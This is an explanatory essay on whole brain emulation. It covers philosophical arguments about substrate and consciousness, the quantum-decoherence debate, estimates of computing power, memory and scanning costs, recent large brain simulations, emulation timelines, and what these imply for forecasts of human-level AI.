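In 2022, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that information processing depends on the material that does it, because processing takes energy and a system's use of energy depends on what it is made of. The brain accounts for about 2% of a person's weight but around 20% of their energy use. It runs on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can need thousands of watts. Thagard concedes that the argument isn't strictly deductive, and claims only that minds and computation depend on their material in some important real cases.

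The argument shows that thinking needs some suitable material, but not that it needs a particular one. A clock also needs energy, but it can keep the same time with a battery or a spring. A simulated brain that used 20 megawatts would need a million times as much power as a real one, but it could still go through the same steps. Energy affects which minds could evolve and which are practical to run. It can also limit speed, and a simulation that took an hour to answer a greeting couldn't hold an ordinary conversation. It could still reason, or talk to people in a simulated world that ran equally slowly.

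### Piccinini on medium independence

Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher, thinks neural computation doesn't depend on living material. In a 2013 paper, he and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued that what matters about spikes is mainly their rate and timing, which silicon circuits could reproduce. He calls such a process medium-independent, a stronger condition than multiple realisability. A mousetrap is multiply realisable because it can be made of wood or plastic, but it isn't medium-independent because it has to catch a physical mouse. An adding machine meets both conditions, since any physical states can represent its numbers if they keep the right relations to each other. The senses give his view some support, because they turn light, sound and pressure into spikes.

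Piccinini's argument works well for whatever the brain does with spikes, but many of Cao's examples involve other signals. The argument could also apply to those signals if a neuron's response depended only on how much of a chemical arrived, where and when, because another medium can represent all three. It couldn't apply to a process whose purpose is to supply a substance, such as a blood vessel delivering glucose to cells, but a simulated brain has no living cells that need glucose.

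The brain's computation can be medium-independent without being digital. Spikes are all-or-nothing, like digits, but their timing varies continuously. Piccinini and Bahar therefore regard neural computation as a separate kind, neither digital nor analogue.

### Continuous brains and digital numbers

Computers store each quantity with a limited number of digits, while voltages and spike times can take any value within a range. If thinking depended on every digit, a digital computer could never copy it. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that an idealised neural network with infinitely precise connection strengths could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. But in 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, with even tiny amounts of noise, such networks can compute no more than a simple machine with a finite number of states.

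Noise also puts a limit on how much precision is worth having. Suppose a signal has noise with a standard deviation of σ, and a computer rounds it to the nearest multiple of Δ. Rounding adds an error of about Δ/√12, so the total is

√(σ² + Δ²/12)

If Δ equals σ, the total is only 4% larger than the original noise. A voltage that ranges over 100 millivolts with 0.1 millivolts of noise would need about 1,000 levels, or 10 bits, and computers routinely use 32. Spike times can be rounded in the same way. In Faisal and Laughlin's simulated axon, the timing of a spike varied by 0.38 milliseconds at the point where it started. Rounding each spike to the nearest tenth of a millisecond would raise that to 0.381 milliseconds.

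Some of the brain's signals aren't continuous. As Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński point out in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, synapses release neurotransmitter in separate packets. The three still reject ordinary computer models of the brain, but on other grounds.

This defence of digital models assumes that what a modeller calls noise is noise. Godfrey-Smith thinks the changing responses of neurons are not just noise, but partly reflect what each cell has been doing. A model that replaced them with random numbers would lose information the brain might use. Fixing this would require a variable for the cell's recent history, not infinite precision. Researchers could find out how much true noise remains by giving a neuron the same input after matched histories.

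### Quantum theories of the mind

The physicist Roger Penrose thinks human understanding involves something no computer can do. He starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so they can't be following those rules. Critics reply that mathematicians would first have to know that their own rules were consistent, which they may be unable to establish.

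Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff propose that the missing ingredient is in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), proteins in the microtubules enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two shapes. Gravity eventually makes each protein settle into one shape, in a way that Penrose thinks no program can compute. If he is right, even a quantum-level simulation based on known physics would leave out something essential.

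The proteins would have to stay in superposition long enough to affect thought. Contact with the surroundings quickly destroys most superpositions, a process called decoherence. Max Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly this would happen. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A collision with any of them is enough to reveal which side it is on, so a superposition of firing and not firing would last about

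τ ≈ 1/(NΛ)

where N is the number of ions and Λ is the rate at which each one collides with other particles. With one ion, τ is about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so with a million it is about 10⁻²⁰. For an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule, Tegmark estimated 10⁻¹³ seconds. He concluded that ordinary neural network models are right to ignore such effects. Even a well-protected quantum process elsewhere in the brain would decohere once it communicated with neurons.

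Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree that a neuron is unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but say that Orch OR doesn't need one. They say Tegmark tested the wrong model of microtubules. He assumed that the disturbance was in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas Orch OR separates atomic nuclei by about their own width, which is about seven orders of magnitude less. After correcting for this and for the electrical properties of the protein and the surrounding water, they calculated that the superposition would last much longer than Tegmark had found. It would last longer still if, as they assumed, ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield the microtubules.

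| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| The same, with corrections (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with shielding as well (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| A neuron firing | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| Speech, thought and movement | 10⁻² to 1 |

They also object that Tegmark's formula for microtubules makes a superposition's lifetime proportional to the square root of the temperature. Superpositions would then be shortest-lived near absolute zero, but experiments show that cold helps to preserve them. *Quantum Models of Mind* replies that the rejoinder makes its own mistake about temperature.

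Tegmark's figure for microtubules may therefore be far too low for Orch OR, but the corrected time is still much shorter than a thought. Only the assumed shielding would make it long enough, and Hagan and colleagues support that assumption with general findings about water and gels, not with measurements of a superposition in a living neuron. A 2025 review, *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, still treats the survival of quantum states in a warm, noisy brain as a key challenge for the theory. Some other quantum theories of mind don't have this problem. Henry Stapp defends one that relies on decoherence in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper.

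Known quantum effects in the nervous system are much easier to simulate. The retina can respond to a single photon, but a modeller can treat the photon's arrival as a random event. If the brain used ordinary quantum computation, a conventional computer might need up to 2ⁿ numbers to represent n quantum bits, or more than 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 quantum bits. A quantum computer could avoid storing all those numbers. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that whether a brain of this kind would rule out digital consciousness depends partly on whether quantum computation counts as digital.

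### Does consciousness require life?

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on a system's functional organisation. In a passage that the philosopher Robert Poczobut quotes in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* ("Is consciousness independent of its substrate?"), Chalmers says the brain's chemical and quantum makeup doesn't matter. To support this, he imagines a silicon backup for someone's brain, with exactly the same organisation, and a switch that transfers control of the body between the two. If the brain experienced red where the backup experienced blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make the person's experience alternate between the colours. But the person would never notice or mention a change, because the organisation stays the same. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the two systems must have the same experiences.

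Godfrey-Smith replies that the backup couldn't have exactly the same organisation. Its timing and its variation from one action to the next would differ, so the person's thoughts and behaviour would change at some level of detail. Chalmers has argued that brains are noisy, so a close approximation is as good as an exact copy. That argument works better for small random differences than for systematic ones. Even if Godfrey-Smith is right, he has removed an argument for silicon consciousness without showing that silicon can't be conscious.

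In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue, without using the thought experiment, that the universe probably contains other sophisticated species, some made of substantially different materials, and that we have no reason to think we are specially favoured with consciousness. This is a reasonable argument against tying consciousness to Earth's biochemistry. But the aliens would presumably be alive, so the argument doesn't show that a computer could be conscious.

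In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that life itself may be necessary. His account draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Seth thinks the most basic predictions help regulate the body and keep it alive, and that feelings arise from this regulation. He considers artificial consciousness unlikely on AI's current path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

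Published replies question different parts of this argument. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the emphasis on biology but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely so heavily on predictive processing. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and expresses doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google go further and argue that life is itself computational. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* contrasts their view with Seth's. If they are right, being alive may not be so different from running a computation.

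People on both sides use analogies that assume what they are trying to prove. Thagard writes that simulated thinking may fail to be conscious, just as simulated ocean waves aren't wet. A commenter in a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Which analogy fits consciousness depends on whether it is a computation or a physical property of living tissue, and that is what they disagree about. For cognition, the calculator is the better comparison, because if a simulated brain solves an equation, somebody can use the answer.

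### Human-like thought without experience

Someone can accept Seth's view and still expect a neuron-level model to reason and speak as a human does. Suppose experience requires metabolism, but a person's next sentence depends only on spikes, synapses and a few chemical concentrations. A model that reproduced those would solve the same problems and tell the same jokes as the person, without feeling anything. It would also say it was conscious, because it would reproduce whatever causes the person to say so. We therefore couldn't use its answer to test whether Seth was right.

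In *Richard Dawkins’ chatbot isn’t conscious*, Seth separates fluent speech from experience, describing a chatbot as "all talk". Language models show that a system can hold a conversation without a metabolism, though they aren't models of the brain.

These beliefs would conflict if the living processes needed for experience also changed what a person thought or said. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes one kind of biological naturalism in which consciousness requires some functional or behavioural sophistication that familiar computers can't achieve. On that view, a model without the relevant processes should eventually behave differently from a person, and researchers could look for the difference. If the living material affected only experience, no behavioural test could detect its absence.

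One can also agree with Chalmers about consciousness and still doubt that a neuron-level model would think. Cao says her argument is compatible with his principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. She doubts whether anything made of other materials could have the brain's organisation. If a neuron-level model lacked that organisation, we couldn't use Chalmers's principle to determine whether the model was conscious, and it might not think like a human.

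## What would each level of detail cost, and when could a human emulation exist?

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain emulation in real time would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirement radically uncertain, because nobody knows which level is enough. The level also determines what a brain scan has to record, which affects how much the scan would cost and how soon anyone could do it.

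### Computing power at each level

The workshop participants thought levels 4 to 6 were the most plausible. The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap estimates that these levels need 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s respectively, as reported by AI Impacts (2015). Much of the jump from level 4 to level 5 comes from modelling the neurons' branches. The roadmap suggests that an accurate model of their shape needs about as many compartments as there are synapses, or 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. At 1,200 operations per millisecond each, those compartments would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s with only the basic ion channels.

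In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power a machine would need to do tasks as well as a brain, whatever software it ran, rather than how much it would need to emulate one. One of his four methods counts the signals reaching synapses. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive each second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to handle each one, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The other methods used artificial systems that match part of the brain, physical limits on energy use, and the brain's capacity for communication. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

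Zanichelli and colleagues considered two models of the whole brain. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses that produce a brief current after each spike. The other has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that weaken as their neurotransmitter runs low. Neither includes neuromodulators, glial cells or lasting plasticity, so neither could form new memories.

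To estimate what such models need, multiply the number of parts by the updates per second and the operations per update, and add the results for neurons and synapses. Suppose the brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and the computer updates all of them every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. A point neuron takes about 4 operations per update, and a five-compartment neuron perhaps 350. If a simple synapse takes 4 operations and the more detailed one takes 8, the simpler model needs

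86 billion × 10,000 × 4 + 100 trillion × 10,000 × 4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

and the five-compartment model needs 8.3 × 10¹⁸. Synapses outnumber neurons by more than 1,000 to 1, so they account for nearly all the work. Making each neuron almost 90 times as expensive adds less than a tenth to the total.

A program can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse needs one update a second instead of 10,000. Each update takes longer, because the program has to calculate how the synapse has changed since the last spike. If an update takes 10 operations for a simple synapse and 100 for a detailed one, the totals fall to 4.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the simpler model and 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the five-compartment model. The five-compartment model now needs 70 times as much computation, so the detail inside a neuron greatly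 affects the total only when the program handles synapses efficiently.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method to save several orders of magnitude even with five-compartment neurons. But on the numbers above it saves a factor of 27, because the computer still has to update the neurons at every step. Skipping steps for the neurons too might not help much. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and each receives one spike a second, the neuron receives a spike about every tenth of a millisecond, so it has few idle steps to skip.

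| Estimate | What the model includes | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Anything that does tasks as well as a brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Calculation above | Point neurons | 4 × 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Calculation above | Five-compartment neurons | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2008 roadmap, level 4 | Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ |
| 2008 roadmap, level 5 | Ion channels and detailed branches | 10²² |
| 2008 roadmap, level 6 | Concentrations of chemicals throughout the cell | 10²⁵ |

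Adding some chemistry to a neuron-level model takes far less computing power than moving down a whole level. Giving each neuron 100 slow chemical variables, as in the earlier example, would add about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The roadmap's estimate for level 6 is ten billion times that.

### Memory and data transfer

A computer also has to store the state of every synapse and move it to the processor for each update. If each synapse needs four 32-bit numbers, or 16 bytes, 100 trillion synapses take up 1.6 petabytes. Reading all of that 10,000 times a second means moving 1.6 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second.

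Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, holds 80 gigabytes of fast memory, reads about 3 terabytes a second, and can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. The table shows how many of these chips the five-compartment model would need to meet each demand if every chip worked at full speed.

| Demand | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating synapses only when spikes arrive |
|---|---|---|
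| Arithmetic | 124,000 | 4,600 |
| Reading synapses from memory | 5.3 million | 530 |
| Storing synapses | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The main limit is memory speed in the first case and memory capacity in the second, rather than arithmetic. Scattered reads are much slower than the chip's full speed, though, so the second case could need several thousand chips rather than 530. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. That range includes the 20,000 chips above, though a language model wrote most of the essay's detailed calculations.

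Processing speed has grown faster than memory speed for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of connections between chips by a factor of 1.4. At those rates, after ten years processors are 243 times as fast, memory about 10 times and connections about 5 times. A large simulation needs fast connections because its chips must keep exchanging spikes, and a chip can't start the next step until it has received the spikes it needs from other chips.

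### The largest simulations so far

The largest detailed model of mouse cortex ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses, spread over 145,728 computing nodes. A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, so the model left out almost seven-eighths of them, including all those in the cerebellum and elsewhere outside the cortex.

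Researchers at Fudan University ran a much larger but simpler model, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes its neurons as integrate-and-fire units with four types of synapse. According to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired seven times a second on average. Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press) describes a run that simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of real speed.

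The Fudan team had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the authors. MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. Each chip's memory limited how many neurons the chip could hold.

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues described a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They divided a brain scan into small blocks and estimated from the scan how strongly each block connects to the others. The cortex's 16 billion neurons were spread over 18,432 blocks, or nearly 900,000 neurons per block, and the other 70 billion neurons over only 1,536 blocks. The program chose individual connections at random, consistent with the estimates between blocks, and drew their strengths and delays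 from bell-shaped distributions. The connections never changed, because the researchers thought too little was known about plasticity to set rules for it across the brain.

The simulation sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1% of what its processors could theoretically do. This was partly because messages between processors averaged only 357 bytes, while network links work efficiently with messages of several thousand bytes. Spikes take time to travel along axons, so the program used those delays to collect messages going the same way and send them together.

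Feng and colleagues also developed a way to avoid storing synapses. If a program generates a neuron's connections from a random seed, it can discard them and generate the same ones again whenever the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. Eugene Izhikevich used the same idea in 2005 to simulate 100 billion neurons on 27 processors, though one second of activity took 50 days. An emulation of a real brain would have to store its connections, because no seed would regenerate the ones that a person's genes and experience produced.

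Both human-scale simulations show that computers can run a level 4 model with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain. They give little evidence about whether level 4 is enough for thought, since neither had the wiring of a real brain. Feng and colleagues illustrate their results with the spikes of 5,638 neurons in normal and epileptic versions of their model. The normal version fires more steadily, but this doesn't test whether it can perceive, remember or decide anything.

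### What a microscope can record

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' work, describes a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Most of the missing data for a human brain would have to come from a scan of its structure.

To map a brain with an electron microscope, technicians preserve it with chemicals, stain its membranes with heavy metals, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. The microscope images each slice with a beam of electrons, and software stacks the images and traces each neuron through them. The stain marks all membranes in much the same way, so the images show little of a synapse's chemistry.

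Expansion microscopy, the method that Boyden and Körding propose for the worm, can show both shape and chemistry. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish two points less than about 250 nanometres apart. If a swelling gel expands the tissue 20-fold in every direction, points that were 12.5 nanometres apart end up 250 nanometres apart, and the microscope can distinguish them.

In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach, which they call LICONN, to trace neurons in the mouse cortex and hippocampus. They labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and a protein found in gap junctions, which are hard to see with an electron microscope. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. One of the fastest electron microscopes, which scans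 with 91 beams, would need about 80 years. But LICONN used a standard light microscope that costs far less than a 91-beam machine, and faster light microscopes already exist for other kinds of imaging.

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Scanning a human brain with 91-beam electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years, so finishing in ten years would require about 19,000 machines.

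### The price of a connectome

For mammals, tracing the neurons has cost more than imaging them. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software loses track of the axon once in every 10,000 slices, it will make about five mistakes, which people then have to find and correct. In the best-known map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, people have fully checked only about 2% of the neurons.

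Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 per neuron for recent work on young zebrafish. Mouse neurons are harder to map because they are larger and have more complicated branches. Checking the nearby part of one pyramidal neuron's axon takes around 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. In 2025, Google researchers reported that an AI system called PATHFINDER made this work 84 times faster on high-quality images, though nobody has shown that it does as well on other kinds of data.

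In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and checking another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. Schons now thinks that expansion microscopy, AI tracing and protein barcodes could do the whole job in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. That depends on these three recent methods working together on a brain far larger than any they have mapped.

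Protein barcodes give each neuron a random combination of proteins, so software can recognise a neuron's fragments even if it loses track of the axon between them. With 25 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. Many of the brain's 86 billion neurons would have to share a barcode, but this causes confusion mainly when neighbours or connected cells match. If a neuron has 5,000 partners, the chance that any of them shares its barcode is only about 0.015%. Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder, because researchers deliver them with viruses, and one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. A living person would also have to receive the viruses before the scan.

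*State of Brain Emulation 2025* sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. To stay within them, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $14 for the mouse and $1.16 for the human. According to the summary, the cost is heading towards $1 by 2030, but this projection is based on a few projects on different animals. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead because the projects also differ in data quality and in the purpose of each map.

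### Choosing what to record

These prices are for the wiring, and recording more proteins adds to them. A microscope can distinguish only a few colours at a time, so researchers label some proteins, image the tissue, wash out the labels and repeat with other proteins. If the microscope can distinguish five labels, recording 30 proteins takes six rounds, so imaging that would have taken one year takes six years on the same machines. If Dalrymple is right that dozens of membrane proteins matter, a scan would therefore cost several times as much as under Koene's plan, which infers synaptic strengths mostly from size and shape.

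The amount of data grows in the same way. Imaging a human brain in one year at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 600 terabits a second in one colour and 18,000 in thirty. Zanichelli and colleagues think compression could reduce this to about 140 terabits a second, which existing data centres could handle. Software may also reduce the number of rounds. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a program to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from structural images alone, and it was accurate on images outside its training data. This works only for proteins whose positions leave some visible trace in the structural images.

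Scanning a brain in more detail than necessary wastes money, but any detail the scan misses may be lost for good. All these methods require a dead brain, and some electron microscopes cut or burn away each layer after imaging it. Suppose a team scans someone's brain this way for shape alone, and later discovers that synapses of the same size have different receptors because of what the person learned. The images wouldn't show the receptors, and there would be no tissue left to label. If the team kept the raw images, researchers could still use them to study features that are visible, such as the size of a synapse.

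This risk is much greater for someone who wants to copy a particular person. A team that wants human-like thought in general can scan another donor's brain, or use averages from other brains to fill in what it missed. Nobody can scan the same person again or go back and record the living brain's activity, which the neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues thought would help an emulation keep its memories.

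Researchers could reduce the risk by testing each level on animals first. They could record a mouse's brain activity, scan its brain with many labels, build a model, and then remove one kind of data at a time to see when the predictions get worse. They could also preserve a brain and delay the scan until they know what to look for, though this works only if preservation keeps the right molecules. McKenzie and colleagues asked people who work on preserving the dead which measurements would convince them that a brain still held a person's identity and most long-term memories. Seventeen of 21 accepted evidence that the connections were traceable, nine accepted maps of molecules, and four said no measurement could convince them.

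### When could a human emulation exist?

The 2008 roadmap projected that supercomputers would be powerful enough for a spiking neural network by 2019, for electrophysiology by 2033 and for the metabolome by 2044. The first date was only a few years too early, since supercomputers passed the required 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the early 2020s. But these dates cover only computing power, and an emulation also needs a map of a human brain, which nobody has yet made.

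Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the other requirements. In his model, emulation arrives when the last of three technologies does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

In the model, emulation arrives only when the last of the three technologies is ready, which makes an early date unlikely. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all three by then would be only 12.5%. Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times with randomly chosen assumptions. In these runs, the level of detail was usually within one level of detailed electrophysiology, the computer's budget was between $1 million and $1 billion, and serious work on scanning began within the next 30 years.

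If emulation ever arrives, Sandberg's model gives a 50% chance that it arrives before 2064, a 25% chance before 2053 and a 2.4% chance before 2040. Computing power was the last technology to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different set of historical data on computers, the median moved to 2059 and the chance of emulation before 2040 rose to 10%. Sandberg warns that the results largely combine his own guesses.

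Sandberg's dates depend heavily on the level of detail, because computing power was often the last requirement to be met. If five compartments per neuron are enough, El Capitan, an American supercomputer with 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, may already be powerful enough to run an efficient emulation program. The remaining obstacles would then be scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg notes that if computers are the bottleneck, people will see working emulations of smaller animals long before a human one, but if neuroscience is the bottleneck, a breakthrough could come suddenly, when computers are already powerful enough to run many human emulations at once.

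More recent forecasts come mainly from people who work on emulation. Schons thinks the first human brain could run on a computer in the next few decades, but not in the next few years. His list of essential components, which is close to the minimum requirements he and Zanichelli set for an emulation, includes modulators and plasticity. Neither model in Zanichelli and colleagues' hardware estimates includes as much, so those estimates don't cover all the hardware that the emulation he has in mind would need. The Allen Institute, where one of Schons's co-authors works, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect emulations of the fly and young zebrafish in three to eight years. The institute also says human emulation is a few decades away and would need something like an entire data centre.

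*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* reports that experts forecast a human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and that these forecasts usually refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds. A frozen model could be enough for that, but an emulation that could hold a job or live for years would need more and would probably arrive later. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 22 practitioners, who ranked emulation as the method of reviving preserved people most likely to be developed first but disagreed about whether an emulation would be the same person.

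| Forecast | Date | Level of detail assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 roadmap (computing power only) | 2019, 2033 or 2044 | Levels 4, 5 and 6 respectively |
| Sandberg | Median 2064, if ever | Around level 5, give or take a level |
| Asimov Press | The next few decades | Wiring, modulators, some non-neuronal cells and plasticity |
| Allen Institute | Fly and zebrafish 2029 to 2034, human a few decades away | The architecture that produces behaviour, with no fixed level |
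| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | Mid-2040s at the earliest | Enough to simulate a few seconds |

Most of the forecasters work on emulation or have written in favour of it, which may bias them towards optimism. Past progress gives a rough check on their forecasts. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the capacity to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, it would be 48 years before scanning a human brain was as quick and cheap as scanning a mouse brain is now. A well-funded project could shorten this by buying more microscopes, and tracing has recently improved much faster than fivefold per decade. But a human emulation that learns would also require knowing which proteins to label and how synapses change over months, and more microscopes wouldn't provide that knowledge.

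## What does the required level of detail imply for forecasts of human-level AI?

Most forecasters think a human brain emulation is decades away. That would delay human-level AI only if building it required copying a brain. The level of detail could also matter to forecasters who use the brain to estimate how much computing power an AI needs, and to engineers who want to borrow the brain's learning methods without copying its cells.

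### Emulation as the way to AI

Hanson expected emulations to arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. *The Age of Em* describes a world in which this happens, some time in the next century or so, and emulations take over most work. On Overcoming Bias, he argued that to build ordinary AI, programmers must find a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, but to build an emulation they only need a substitute for what each kind of brain cell does. An emulation also requires a brain scan and powerful computers, but if the cells are simple, there is less to record and less to calculate. So he thought the order depended mainly on whether brains or brain cells are easier to model.

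Hanson acknowledged that he could be wrong if human-level intelligence can have a much simpler design than the one evolution found, while evolution's design depends on complicated cells that nobody can simplify. He thought this unlikely because people do a very wide range of tasks, while the AI systems of the time did only a few, and because the cells that handle the first stages of sight and hearing had proved fairly simple to model.

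A single language model can now write software, translate and answer legal questions, so the argument from narrowness no longer holds. Hanson's comparison also left out machine learning. Programmers wrote a fairly short learning procedure and ran it on an enormous amount of text, so they didn't have to find a substitute for each human ability. The result is complicated, but nobody had to design or understand the complications. His bet about cells is still open. Worm models have progressed slowly mostly because modellers lack measurements, so the slow progress doesn't show that the cells are too complicated to model.

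In 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded the Allen Institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's forecasts in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these by 2045, partly because of what he and Greaves called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that neuroscientists find more variation the closer they look, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more.

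Kurzweil expected progress to speed up instead, so that the 21st century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its early years. In his reply, *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He usually answered claims about the brain's complexity by pointing to the small size of the genome.

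Neuroscience since 2011 fits Allen's brake fairly well. For example, the map of possible neuropeptide links in the worm came nearly 40 years after its first wiring diagram. But better tools have partly offset this by making neurons much cheaper to map. AI developers mostly avoided the brake by building systems without a detailed understanding of the brain.

Kurzweil predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Many forecasters now take that date seriously, but even if it proves correct, he will have been largely wrong about how AI would get there. Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Kurzweil calculated a $1,000 computer would match the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023. Nvidia's H100 chip costs far more than $1,000 and does about 300 times fewer ordinary operations per second. Kurzweil also expected scientists to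 reverse-engineer the brain by about 2030, which looks very unlikely.

### The brain as a measure of computing needs

A forecaster can use the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs without expecting anyone to copy the brain. Moravec did this in 1988. He estimated from the retina that the brain does about 10¹³ operations per second, projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to Yudkowsky, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

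Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt in her 2020 biological anchors report. She wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation the brain does, then how much computation would be needed to train an artificial network that does the same amount. She then worked out when someone could afford that training, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets.

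The brain estimate came from Carlsmith's work, which relies partly on counts of synapses and spikes. In simplified form, the training requirement is

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per example) × (number of examples)

The number of training examples depends on how many adjustable parameters the network has, which play roughly the role of synaptic strengths in a brain. Yudkowsky describes a case with 300 trillion parameters and 10 trillion rounds of training. If running the network takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of experience, in line with Carlsmith's central estimate, and each round uses one second of experience, training takes 10²⁸ FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

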